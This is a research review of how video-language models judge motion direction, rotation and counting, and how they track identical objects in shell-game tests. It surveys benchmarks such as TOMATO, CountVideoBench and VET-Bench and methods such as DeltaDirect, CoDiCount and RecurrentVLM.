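Weak binding seems to be the smaller part of the problem. On cut-outs over photographs, the team found that the tuned model's answers were 12.1 points less accurate than the probe at the answer position, which was right about 73% of the time. So of the 39 points the model lost between the easiest and hardest versions, roughly 27 were lost because even a probe could no longer read the direction at that position. A probe on the encoder's output still reads it in 88.8% of these clips, which means that much of the loss happens inside the language model, before the final step.

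### How DeltaDirect works

Whatever the exact cause, a clearer direction signal in the language model's input should help. DeltaDirect adds a second training task to produce one.

The method starts with the projector's output for two neighbouring frames. It subtracts the first frame's tokens from the second's, position by position, and averages the differences over the N positions in the frame:

δₜ = (1/N) Σₙ (Fₜ₊₁[n] − Fₜ[n])

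Anything that stays the same in both frames largely cancels out. A small linear layer then has to predict, from δₜ alone, which way the object moved. Because software drew the clips, the object's centre cₜ is known exactly, and the correct answer is

mₜ = (cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) / ‖cₜ₊₁ − cₜ‖

Dividing the displacement by its length removes speed, so an object that moves 30 pixels to the right gets the same target, (1, 0), as one that moves 5 pixels. Leftward movement gets (−1, 0), and a move of 30 pixels across and 40 along the vertical axis gets (0.6, 0.8). The squared error of the prediction is added to the usual training loss for the model's written answers. This error adjusts only the projector and the small extra layer. The team discards the extra layer after training, so the finished model runs exactly as before.

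Applying this extra loss to the projector's output raised average accuracy over the four synthetic versions to 85.9%, compared with 79.3% for tuning without it. Applying the same loss at the answer position, where the team had found the gap, lowered accuracy to 27.7%. When the team gave the extra layer both frames side by side instead of their difference, average accuracy over all their direction tests fell from 76.7% to 70.8%. That layer could in principle have learned to subtract, so again the model had the information but did not use it well.

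### Results on synthetic and real clips

DeltaDirect's headline result is a rise from 25.9% to 85.9% on the synthetic clips. Ordinary tuning on MoDirect-Inst accounts for 53 of those 60 points and the extra loss for under seven, although it adds 11.5 points on the hardest version. (Lee and colleagues gave the final score as 85.4% in the summary published for ICML, a machine-learning conference.)

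MoDirect-RealBench tests models on real footage from three existing collections. It has 722 clips of people pushing or pulling objects from Something-Something V2, 899 clips of people walking, jogging or running from KTH, and 403 clips from TOMATO, a broader test of reasoning about time. Although the model trained only on synthetic shapes, its average score on the real clips rose from 43.1% to 58.6% with ordinary tuning and to 64.5% with DeltaDirect.

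The first two collections offer only left and right as answers, so chance is 50%. Untuned, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 52.2% on the pushing and pulling clips and 50.3% on the people on foot. With DeltaDirect it scored 80.7% and 74.6%, or about 61% and 49% after correcting for guessing, which is a real improvement but still far from reliable. TOMATO's scores rose less. The KTH clips also allow a shortcut, because people usually face the way they walk and a single frame may show it. Tuning on plain shapes can't teach a model to use that cue, but it could have made the model better at answering "left" or "right" from cues it could already detect. Running the same clips with one frame each would help to show whether the model relies on motion or on the direction people face.

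The training did little harm to performance on other tasks. LLaVA-Video-7B's average rose from 69.4% to 69.8% on five general video tests, and from 47.3% to 48.5% on four tests of finer detail. However, in free descriptions of cooking videos, the tuned model tended to mention directions of movement that the footage didn't always support. The method improved direction scores in every model the team tried except mPLUG-Owl3.

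### Have the models of 2026 got past this?

As of early December 2026, this year's leading models appear to have no published scores on MoDirect. The two commercial models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, date from 2025 and 2024.

The closest substitute for a direct test is a study of instrument dials, *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026). The researchers filmed three kinds of gauge while a machine moved the indicator steadily up, steadily down, or up and then down. They gave four models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) five frames per second and asked for the readings over time.

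In most cases the models' readings didn't follow the indicator's direction. On one Vernier gauge, an instrument with two sliding scales, both GPT models reported steadily rising values while the true value fell. In other runs, the reading stayed constant or changed in steps, repeating for several frames while the indicator kept moving. All four models could read the clock shown in the video almost perfectly, so they had access to the frames and could read fine detail in them. To pass, a model had to keep its average error within 5% of the scale, and its readings had to closely track the true values. Only GPT-5.4 passed, and only on the linear gauge when the indicator moved in one direction.

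Reading a dial is harder than saying "left" or "right", because a model may detect that the needle is rising and still misread the scale. In the one setting that Fu and colleagues ran ten times, Gemini 3 Flash failed every time, but its readings had an average correlation of 0.61 with the true values, so it was broadly following the movement. The dial results are good evidence that models from early 2026 could not track simple motion precisely, and weaker evidence that they could not name its direction. Models also had trouble with camera motion. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), no model got more than 24.3% on a six-way choice about how the camera moved.

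## Can models judge rotation and count moving things?

Models score lower on judging rotation and counting moving things than on judging direction, and one widely used open model appears to do no better than guessing on rotation. To tell which way a circle slid, a model has to compare the circle's position at two moments. A spinning wheel may stay in one place, so its position may not show that it is turning. To count correctly, a model has to keep track of every object or repetition.

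### TOMATO, skill by skill

TOMATO, the source of some of the real clips in the previous section, separates these skills most clearly. In *TOMATO*, Shangguan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models could answer many questions in earlier video tests from one frame, a few frames or frames in the wrong order. To make such shortcuts harder, they wrote 1,484 questions about 1,417 videos, 805 of which they recorded or generated themselves. In typical counting clips, a person draws triangles in the air, a car drives in circles or simulated objects collide.

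When the test appeared in 2024, the best model scored 57.3 percentage points below people, so it got less than 43% right. Scores have risen since. Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Motion Understanding and Temporal Reasoning on Tomato (test)*, listed GPT-5 at 53% in February 2026, and both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro between 48% and 49%. These overall scores don't show which skills improved.

*VIDEOVERA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent source of scores by skill. Its four columns show versions of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One is the original. The team trained the other three on questions about directions, routes and the order of events. They rewarded one for correct answers, rewarded another for correct intermediate steps as well, and had the third imitate worked answers. Scores are in percent correct.

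| | Original model | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and steps | Imitation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 45.4 | 56.6 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 403 |
| Visual cues | 41.4 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 41.4 | 70 |
| Shape and trend | 38.6 | 40.8 | 39.5 | 35.9 | 223 |
| Velocity and frequency | 32.4 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 28.6 | 210 |
| Action count | 30.1 | 37.0 | 34.6 | 25.7 | 292 |
| Rotation | 22.0 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 286 |
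| Overall | 34.8 | 38.5 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 1,484 |

All four versions score lowest on rotation. Ma and colleagues give no chance level for it, but Lee and colleagues put chance at 19.0% for TOMATO's direction questions, and it is about 17% for most of the counting questions, which have six options. If chance is similar for rotation, all four scores are consistent with guessing, because luck can move a score near 20% by four or five points either way on 286 questions. The original model did better on direction, where its 45.4% is about what it would score if it knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest.

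The training didn't improve scores on rotation. Some of the training questions covered a camera turning left or right along a route, but none covered a spinning object, so the result shows only that the skills in the training set didn't carry over to rotation.

A category average can also hide large differences between kinds of clip. In *WOVEN* (2026), a base model scored 9.4% on velocity and frequency questions about people and 20.5% on those about objects. The 9.4% score is low enough to suggest that the model kept choosing the same kind of wrong answer. After fine-tuning on the project's full mix of data, the model scored 42.2% on the questions about people.

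### Why rotation is harder than direction

Viewpoint is part of the difficulty. As with the ceiling fan in the first section, clockwise and counterclockwise swap when the viewer changes sides, so the right answer depends on which side the camera is on and which side the question means. When a turntable is seen edge-on, the viewer has to judge depth to tell which way it is turning. If a mark on it moves right, the table is turning counterclockwise as seen from above when the mark is on the near side, and clockwise when it is on the far side.

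A spinning object may also stay in one place, so the position of its centre, which was enough to tell leftward from rightward motion, doesn't reveal the spin. A model has to use the changing orientation of a spoke, a handle or a printed mark, which may be small enough to stay within one or two visual tokens. A plain disc has no such feature, so its rotation can't be seen.

Rotation also differs mathematically from left-right motion. The linear probe in the previous section could easily tell left from right because it only had to subtract an early position from a late one. No such sum works for rotation. Suppose that each position of a clock hand contributes one number when it appears in the early frame and another when it appears in the late frame, and that a positive total means "clockwise" and a negative total means "counterclockwise". The clockwise moves from 12 to 4, from 4 to 8 and from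 8 to 12 use each position's early number once and its late number once. So do the counterclockwise moves from 12 to 8, from 8 to 4 and from 4 to 12. Both sets therefore add up to the same total, which can't be positive for one set and negative for the other.

The two positions have to interact. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are the early and late positions of the mark, measured from the hub with y pointing up, then for turns of less than half a circle the sign of

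x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

gives the answer, with positive for counterclockwise and negative for clockwise. A language model can learn to combine frames in this way, but it has to learn it, and questions about sliding objects won't necessarily teach it.

Models also struggle to judge direction when objects change position, so their difficulty with rotation can't be due only to the object's centre staying still. *CycliST* (2025) shows models objects travelling around an orbit, and the only possible answers are clockwise and counterclockwise. The models scored at or below 50%, which is the guessing level. A score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model reversed the directions, because a reply that named neither counted as wrong.

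Models can also misjudge the orientation of a single picture. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked models to identify the rotation. They show one picture that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong and another that GPT-5 got wrong, both easy for people. Rotating a whole photograph is different from rotating an object inside it, but a model that misjudges orientation in individual frames cannot reliably detect rotation by comparing them.

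Noticing that an object has rotated is also a different skill from measuring how far it has turned. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) therefore tests rotation with eight tasks, which range from detecting it to stating the exact angle and picking the view that a given rotation would produce. TOMATO has a single rotation score, so readers can't tell from it which of these steps a model fails.

### How a wheel appears to turn backwards

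Sparse frame sampling can also make a wheel appear to turn backwards, as the first section explained, and reasoning cannot correct this.

If a wheel with one white mark makes three quarters of a turn clockwise every second, frames sampled once per second show the mark at 12 o'clock, then at 9, 6 and 3, as if the wheel were making quarter turns counterclockwise. A different frame rate can change the apparent rotation.

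| Frames per second | Clockwise turn between frames | What the frames appear to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 360° | No movement |
| 1 | 270° | 90° counterclockwise |
| 1.5 | 180° | Either direction |
| 2 | 135° | 135° clockwise |
| 3 | 90° | 90° clockwise |

The direction comes out right when the wheel makes less than half a turn between frames. This is the sampling rule from the first section: for a wheel that turns r times per second, the number of frames per second, f, must satisfy

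f > 2r

A wheel with n identical spokes instead of one mark looks the same after every 1/n of a turn, so the condition becomes f > 2nr. With five spokes, the wheel in the table needs more than 7.5 frames per second instead of more than 1.5.

Ordinary traffic can exceed this limit even at a camera's full frame rate. A car wheel two metres around turns about seven times a second at 50 kilometres per hour. If the wheel has one mark, showing which way it turns takes about 14 frames per second. If it has five identical spokes, that rises to about 70, more than twice what a 30-frame-per-second camera records, so people watching the clip can also see the wheel turning backwards. A question about the wheel's direction is fair only if other evidence, such as the car's direction of travel, can answer it.

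Missing frames probably don't explain most of TOMATO's low scores, though. In *The Shape of Time*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3.5-4B with 8, 16 and 32 frames per video. Its overall TOMATO score was 33.4%, 35.6% and 36.4%, respectively. The gain could be larger on fast rotation, which the overall score doesn't separate out.

### Three different counting tasks

Counting in a video can mean counting the objects, counting how many of them make a given movement, or counting how often one movement repeats. The ducks in the first section illustrated the first two tasks. To count repetitions, such as how many times a sheep jumps a fence, a model needs to follow only one animal, but it has to notice where each jump begins and ends.

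Tests often group different counting tasks under one heading. TOMATO's "action count" covers how many times a hand moves, a car completes a lap or simulated objects collide. VLM4D's counting questions instead cover how many objects make a given movement, and the top models did worst on this type of question.

However, a model can do well on VLM4D's counting questions simply by giving small numbers. Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CountVideoBench*, examined the correct answers in nine video tests with counting questions. In VLM4D, the median answer is one, and the three most common answers account for 78% of the videos. The other eight tests have the same problem, with the three most common answers covering between 45% and 93% of the videos. There is very little published evidence on how well models count larger numbers of moving objects.

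### Counting up to fifty

CountVideoBench avoids the preference for small numbers by including 100 computer-generated videos for each of 26 counts between 5 and 50, or 2,600 videos in total. The counts lie close to 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Around 30, for example, the videos contain 28, 29, 30, 31 or 32 objects, so Chapus and colleagues can check whether a model distinguishes nearby counts.

Each five-second video shows cubes or spheres of one colour on a white ground. The objects stay still while the camera turns, so the test is of counting objects rather than movements, but it still requires information from several frames. In 83% of the videos, at least one object leaves the picture. A model that relies on one frame may miss objects, and one that adds up the counts from every frame will count most objects many times.

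Chapus and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. They gave each model ten frames from each video and asked questions such as how many red cubes the video contained. No model gave the exact number more than 27.6% of the time.

The 3.8% that a model would get by always giving the same number makes the best score look more impressive than it is. A model could estimate the rough size of the group correctly but always answer with the nearest of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. It would be exactly right on six of the 26 counts, or 23.1% of the videos, without distinguishing 29 from 30.

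Real models favour certain numbers, though each has its own set. Their accuracy peaks when the true count is a preferred number and drops sharply at the counts next to it. Most of the models answer with only a few numbers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro use a wider range, but their answers also cluster around some numbers. The peaks are therefore poor evidence of counting ability, because a model that often gives the same answer will be right whenever that answer matches the true count.

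Chapus and colleagues take the uneven accuracy as proof that the growing difficulty of larger counts isn't the main cause of failure. Their argument is partly sound, because if difficulty alone determined accuracy, accuracy should fall steadily from 5 to 50 objects, and in some models it doesn't. But a preference for certain numbers may itself result from difficulty. People who can't count a crowd exactly also tend to give a round number. Finding the underlying cause would require knowing whether a model's features distinguish 29 objects from 30 before it produces an answer.

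Chapus and colleagues suspect the problem starts in the vision encoder. Many encoders learned from pictures paired with captions, and captions rarely depend on whether a picture shows 29 objects or 30. If they are right, adding more frames will not be enough, because the encoder represents quantity poorly in each frame.

### Counting repetitions from the compressed file

Sampling also makes repeated movements hard to count. A model that receives one frame per second can miss several claps between two frames, and those frames don't show how many it missed. But the video file also contains information about movement between the sampled frames. To save space, a video codec (the software that compresses a video) stores many parts of a picture as instructions to copy a block from another frame and shift it. These shifts, called motion vectors, form a rough record of movement at nearly the full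 frame rate.

Li, Ding and Li (2026), in *Counting Beyond Frames*, use this record to count. Their method, CoDiCount, divides the picture into a four-by-four grid and tracks the direction of movement in each cell. It removes movement shared by the whole picture, which mostly comes from the camera, then tests each possible count against the remaining directions.

Suppose a hand traces three circles. Its direction of movement also makes three full turns, from right to down to left to up and so on. If the software subtracts three steady turns from the sequence of directions, all of them line up. If it subtracts two or four, they remain spread out. In symbols, the direction that remains at moment i, for a candidate count n, is

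φᵢ = θᵢ − 2πn·sᵢ

Here θᵢ is the observed direction and sᵢ is the share of the total movement completed so far, from 0 to 1. Because sᵢ measures movement instead of time, it doesn't increase while the hand rests. The method also tries adding the turns, in case the hand is rotating the other way. It works for back-and-forth movement too, such as a wave, which has only two directions, because subtracting the correct n leaves directions that all fall within the same half circle.

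CoDiCount turns the neatness of the result into a score ℓ(n) for each count and uses it to adjust the model's own probabilities:

new p(n) ∝ p(n) · e^ℓ(n)

The method doesn't change the model's weights, and the model still has to identify what the question asks it to count. Li and colleagues applied the method to Dream-VL and LaViDa, two open models that fill in the whole answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The table compares their scores with the best scores Li and colleagues list for commercial models.

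| | Dream-VL | Dream-VL with CoDiCount | LaViDa | LaViDa with CoDiCount | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionBench, repetition count | 23.0 | 57.5 | 23.2 | 55.2 | 57.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| TOMATO, action count | 31.5 | 43.2 | 17.8 | 30.5 | 36.3 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| SVCBench, all counting | 26.4 | 29.1 | 15.1 | 22.8 | 29.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| SVCBench, periodic activities | 0.0 | 66.1 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 3.2 (GPT-5.4) |

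The TOMATO comparison is dated because the scores for commercial models come from 2024. In SVCBench, models keep a running count as a video plays, and the scoring is strict. An answer of 11 when the correct count is 10 earns about 0.14 of a point, and being off by one when the correct count is 4 earns almost nothing. Even so, people score 96.1 overall.

The gains are large but concentrated in certain kinds of video. On TOMATO, Dream-VL's accuracy on human actions rose from 14.0% to 70.2%. If that group has 57 questions, which would fit those percentages, it accounts for 32 of the 34 additional correct answers in the whole category. That makes sense, because a hand drawing circles repeats a cycle, unlike a series of collisions. The gains on MotionBench were similarly uneven, at 69 points on gaming clips and six on industrial ones. On SVCBench, a gain of 66 points on periodic activities raised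 the overall score by less than three. Unless other categories got worse, periodic activities can make up only about 4% of that test.

### Was the information missing from the frames?

Li and colleagues conclude that the gains come from evidence that the sampled frames don't contain. This must be at least partly right for fast movements. Dream-VL received 16 frames per video, which is 1.6 frames per second for a ten-second clip. By the sampling condition above, those frames aren't enough to determine the number of waves if a hand waves more than 0.8 times a second.

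The method also depends on the order of movements, not just on how much movement there is. Shuffling the motion vectors in time while keeping their values lowered Dream-VL's overall SVCBench score from 29.1 to 24.2, almost exactly what it scored without the count scores.

But CoDiCount supplies both a denser record of motion and a procedure that does the counting. One of the team's own checks suggests that the procedure matters a great deal. For Dream-VL, the full version also shows the model pieces of the picture from between the sampled frames, chosen where the codec recorded the most motion. With those pieces but without the count scores, Dream-VL got 26.0% on MotionBench and 28.1% on TOMATO, compared with 23.0% and 31.5% for the unmodified model. The extra visual evidence alone therefore made little difference. A cleaner test would calculate the count scores only from movement between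 the 16 sampled frames and measure how much of the gain remained.

Slow events provide stronger evidence that sampling isn't the only problem. *The Low-Frequency Trap*, by Baskar, Islam and colleagues, varied the number of events in a video and the time between them. Performance collapsed once there were more than about four events, even when they were visually distinct and one or two seconds apart. The models merged separate events and reported intermediate states that had never occurred. Models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters broke down at nearly the same point. *Omnia de EgoTempo* (2025) found that counting actions in first-person footage also remained unsolved when models received one frame per second.

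## Can models keep track of one object among identical ones?

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups, slides the cups around and asks where the ball is. The last frame doesn't show which cup hides the ball, so a viewer has to follow that cup through every move. At the start of 2026, video models did no better than guessing. By the autumn, the strongest could solve short games if they reasoned before answering.

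### A test with nothing to go on but movement

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) introduces VET-Bench, a set of 100 computer-generated clips. Half show a ball under cups, and half show three playing cards, with the queen of hearts briefly face up before it turns over. Each clip has three identical objects and five swaps and runs for about 12 seconds, two for the opening and two for each swap. After the opening, no frame shows where the target is, and no arrows or labels mark the swaps.

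Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and all 16 existing models scored close to that. Gemini 3 Pro found the ball in 34% of the cup clips. With 50 clips per game, a guesser's score can vary by about 13 points either way by luck, so a score in the mid-40s would be weak evidence of tracking. Liu and Lee call the game easy for people but publish no human score.

Most models were nearly perfect on clips without swaps, in which the ball stays where it was last visible. A single swap lowered their scores sharply, and a few more brought them down to chance. Using two cups instead of three didn't help, even though the answer then depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

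### Three ways to lose the ball

Some models gave only an answer option, apparently chosen at random. Others described the opening correctly but summed up the whole shuffle in one sentence. Kimi-K2.5, for example, wrote that the ball was under the middle cup and that the cups moved around and "return to their original positions", then answered "middle". Because the three cups are identical, the row looks the same after the shuffle even though a different cup may be in the middle.

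The third kind of error came from models that reason at length. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash listed the swaps one by one and updated the ball's position correctly after each, but these often weren't the swaps in the clip. They even listed swaps for clips that had none, including seven from Gemini 3 Flash for a clip where nothing moved after the opening. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of such clips, both models were nearly always right. They had seen the ball, so the question about the end of the video probably led them to describe the shuffle that usually follows.

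A list of swaps is only useful if nearly every entry is right. Suppose a model identifies each swap correctly with probability q and otherwise names one of the other two pairs at random. After n swaps, its chance of choosing the right cup is

P(n) = 1/3 + 2/3 · ((3q − 1)/2)ⁿ

A model that follows 80% of swaps correctly would find the ball in 45% of five-swap clips. A model that follows 60% correctly would score 34%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. A chance-level score after five swaps therefore doesn't prove that a model can't follow any of the shuffle. The sharp drop in accuracy after one swap is stronger evidence of that, because errors can't have accumulated over several swaps.

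### An older test with easier clips

The Perception Test, a 2023 collection of filmed videos, includes 189 cup-game clips in its test split. Liu and Lee found that many don't require tracking. Some have see-through cups or cups of different colours or shapes, and two end with someone lifting the cups. Removing clips with such clues left 107, of which 65 have exactly three cups and at least one swap.

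Liu and Lee report that Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 80% on the full set to 36% on the 107 clips and 31% on the 65. The 80% can't come from asking the same question once about each of the 189 clips. The model got 39 of the 107 right, so even a perfect score on the 82 clips they removed would give it only 64% overall. The 80% must include other questions or other videos, so the fall to 31% overstates the effect of the visual clues. The low scores on the filtered clips still show that the failure isn't limited to computer graphics.

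### How many frames does a swap need?

Following identical objects from frame to frame is possible only if they don't move too far in between. Liu and Lee state the condition as

2d < Δ

where d is the furthest that any object moves from one frame to the next and Δ is the smallest gap between two objects. If the condition holds, each object is still within d of its old position and every other object is further from that position, so matching by distance always picks the right one.

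They made each swap last two seconds so that even a model receiving one frame per second would get at least two frames per swap. They call this the theoretical minimum, but it is too few by their own condition. If neighbouring cups are 10 units apart, the condition requires a cup to move less than 5 units between frames. At one frame per second, a cup that takes its neighbour's place travels at least 10 units in two steps, so at least one step is 5 units or longer. The outer cups have to travel at least 20 units to change places, which takes more than four steps, or more than two frames per second. The cups' curved paths raise the required frame rate further.

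At one frame per second, a model may see the two cups in their places, then halfway across with one in front of the other, then in their places again. It would see the same three frames if the cups had moved out and gone back instead of swapping. But the middle frame shows which two cups moved, so a viewer who knows that every such movement is a complete swap can work out the answer without following either cup.

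Sparse sampling may therefore account for some of the errors models made when they received one frame per second, but it doesn't explain why models also fail with many more frames. In *Ask About the Right Moment*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B eight frames per second, or 16 steps per swap, and it found the ball in 28% of the cup clips. When they gave it 16 frames per second and made the frames larger, it scored 24%. With the same change, the 32-billion-parameter version went from 32% to 30%.

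### Seeing the swaps and keeping track of them

A model can lose the ball because it misreads the swaps or because it can't keep track of their combined effect. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2026) tests mainly for the second problem, using a shell game without video. The model reads where the ball starts and then receives ten swaps, either as text such as "1 swap 3" or as pictures that highlight the two shells' numbers in green.

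The table shows selected scores in percent correct, all from runs in which the models reasoned before answering. For the last column, the models first converted each picture into text, then worked from the text.

| | Swaps as text | Swaps as pictures | Pictures converted to text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 36.6 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.8 | 32.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 38.8 | 100 |
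| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 77.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 99.0 | – |
| Random choice | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Writing out the steps matters even when models get the swaps as text instead of video. Models that answered straight away scored close to 33% on the text version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.4% this way and 100% when it worked step by step.

The gap between text and pictures is harder to interpret. GPT-4o and five other models named the swap in a single picture correctly every time, so Cohen and Mooney conclude that the main weakness is in reasoning about images, not in perceiving them. But they tested perception one picture at a time, while the game presents ten together, so a model could read each picture correctly alone and still mix them up during the game.

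Training on one form of the game didn't carry over to the other. After reinforcement learning on text swaps, the small open model Gemma 3 4B scored 92.2% on text and 27.4% on pictures. After the same training on pictures, it scored 90.4% on pictures and 39.4% on text.

In the clearest case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main difficulty of the video game is seeing which cups changed places. The model solved every ten-swap game in Cohen and Mooney's sample in both forms, but it stayed near chance on VET-Bench, where it has to recognise the swaps from movement. It scored 56% on VideoReasonBench, an earlier video test in which red arrows mark the swaps.

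### Is the game too hard for these models in principle?

Liu and Lee also argue that there is a mathematical limit on how well models can track identical objects. They start from the fact that the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left with middle and then middle with right takes it to the right. The same two swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle. A model therefore has to combine all the swaps in sequence.

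To measure how much computation this takes, they compare it with the problem of deciding whether a long list of instructions to swap neighbours returns five items in a row to their original order. In 1989 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that this is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that a circuit can solve if its depth (the number of steps it performs one after another) grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

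Liu and Lee turn any such list into a video by adding a short scene for each instruction, in which two objects swap places, one passing above the other. A system that can always tell whether all the objects in a video have returned to their starting places can also solve the list puzzle, so tracking five or more identical objects must be at least as hard as solving that puzzle.

The task is also no harder than that, because a circuit can work out the rearrangement between each frame and the next, combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. Sixteen rearrangements take four rounds of combining.

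Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have a fixed number of layers. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. Liu and Lee assume, as most theorists do, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can track five identical objects through videos of every length without writing out intermediate steps. Writing out steps avoids the limit because each new token adds another pass through the network.

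The theorem doesn't explain the scores on VET-Bench. It applies to five or more objects and sequences of unlimited length, while the clips have three objects and five swaps. Three objects allow only 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of five swaps, and a large enough network could in principle store the result of each. Liu and Lee acknowledge that shortcuts may exist for fewer than five objects. Models also already fail after a single swap, when there are no successive swaps to combine.

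### Can a model learn to answer without written steps?

To support their argument with an experiment, Liu and Lee trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 cup clips, giving it only the final answers. After 60 passes through the clips, its accuracy was still no better than chance. This shows that the skill is hard to learn from final answers alone, but not that the model is incapable of it.

In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) succeeded with more detailed feedback, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B to name the ball's position after every two frames as well as at the end. At test time the model wrote only its final answer, a single token, and got all 100 VET-Bench clips right, but it scored 37% on cup games with 16 swaps.

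To find out why, the team used linear probes to look for the ball's position in each layer during a version of the game with one picture per swap. About every two swaps, the first layer where a probe could read the position moved one attention layer deeper. The model has eight attention layers, which let each token draw on information from earlier tokens, and after about ten swaps there were no deeper ones left. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model combines each swap with the previous result one layer deeper until it runs out of layers.

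However, ten swaps can't be a hard limit for this design. In another of the team's experiments, the same model trained on twice as many games of this kind, with feedback on every ball, and got at least 90% right at 30 swaps. At 50 swaps, more than it had seen in training, it still fell to between 20% and 44%. In theory, eight layers that combined results in pairs could handle 2⁸ = 256 swaps, but the model apparently learned to go through the swaps one after another, which uses up layers much faster.

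The team's own design, RecurrentVLM, lets each attention layer use its own earlier output, so the layer can update the ball's position as the video plays. It scored 91% on the 16-swap cup games after training on at most eight swaps, and 99% on 50-swap picture games after training on at most 30. Keeping the latest state seems to make the model lose earlier details. On general questions from the Perception Test, RecurrentVLM scored 1.8 points lower overall than the ordinary fine-tuned model, and 7.7 points lower on questions about the order of events.

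### Writing down the path

Liu and Lee's solution is one of several training methods that have a model write out positions over time. It relies on Molmo2's existing ability to write an object's coordinates every half second when told to track it. But when asked where the queen of hearts ends up, Molmo2 answers "Left" without tracking anything.

To connect the two, Liu and Lee fine-tuned the model on 300 short texts, each containing a made-up path and the answer that follows from it. They used no video and computed the training loss only on the answer, so that the model would keep its existing way of tracking. Training took three minutes on one GPU. The new version, Molmo2-SGCoT, scored 92% on the cup clips and 90% on the cards.

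In one cup clip, the model wrote these horizontal positions for the cup with the ball, on a scale from 0 at the left edge of the picture to 1,000 at the right (a selection):

| Time | Position | Place in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 219 | Left |
| 4 s | 502 | Middle |
| 8 s | 502 | Middle |
| 10 s | 217 | Left |
| 12 s | 505 | Middle |

Between four and eight seconds, the other two cups swapped places twice while this cup did not move. The answer, "middle", follows from the last position alone. At each step, the model only has to find the cup nearest to the position it has just written, rather than work out the whole shuffle at once. As with direction of movement, a little training taught the model to use information it already had.

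When Molmo2-SGCoT fails, its path usually jumps from one cup to another. In one failed clip, the position moved from 292 to 765, almost half the width of the picture, in half a second. A simple check for impossible jumps could catch some of these errors.

The skill doesn't carry over well. Yang and colleagues report that the model scored 32.7% on the 107 filtered clips from the Perception Test, no better than guessing. Ye and colleagues found that it scored 70% on cup games with 16 swaps and 33.6% on Cohen and Mooney's picture game. The method doesn't suit the picture game, which has no continuous path to follow.

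Yang and colleagues used a separate program to track the cups. Their method, Track, Then Bind, numbers the cups, asks the model which one covers the ball just after someone hides it, and then looks up where that cup ended up. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it solved every VET-Bench clip. When the team kept the numbered tracks but asked the model where the ball was at the end, the score on the cup clips fell to 28%. So the model could recognise the right cup when the ball was hidden but couldn't keep track of it. Real clips were still difficult. The method got 51.4% of them right, and most errors occurred because the model chose the wrong cup at the start or the tracker lost one of the other cups.

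### The models of late 2026

Commercial models have improved greatly since the first VET-Bench results. The table combines percent-correct scores from Yang and colleagues and from Ye and colleagues. The 107 real clips come from the Perception Test.

| | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Real clips | Cups, 16 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34 | 40 | 36.4 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 96 | 68.2 | – |
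| GPT-6.1 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 30 | 26 | – | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84 | 92 | – | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96 | 100 | – | 34 |
| Molmo2-SGCoT | 92 | 90 | 32.7 | 70 |
| Random choice | 33 | 33 | 33.3 | 33 |

GPT-6.1 probably did not get its scores by memorising public videos. It also solved 56 card clips that Yang and colleagues had generated and never released. When they flipped the real clips left to right, its accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 91.3%. Adding the outside tracker lowered its score on the real clips from 92.5% to 71.0%.

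GPT-6 Sol does no better than guessing on the cup clips when it answers directly, but it scores 84% when it reasons in writing first. Reasoning helps only if a model can detect the swaps, however. Gemini 3 Pro also reasoned before answering, as did the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which scored between 22% and 28%. The reasoning does not have to be long. GPT-6.1 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the real clips, using an average of 125 reasoning tokens per clip compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5.

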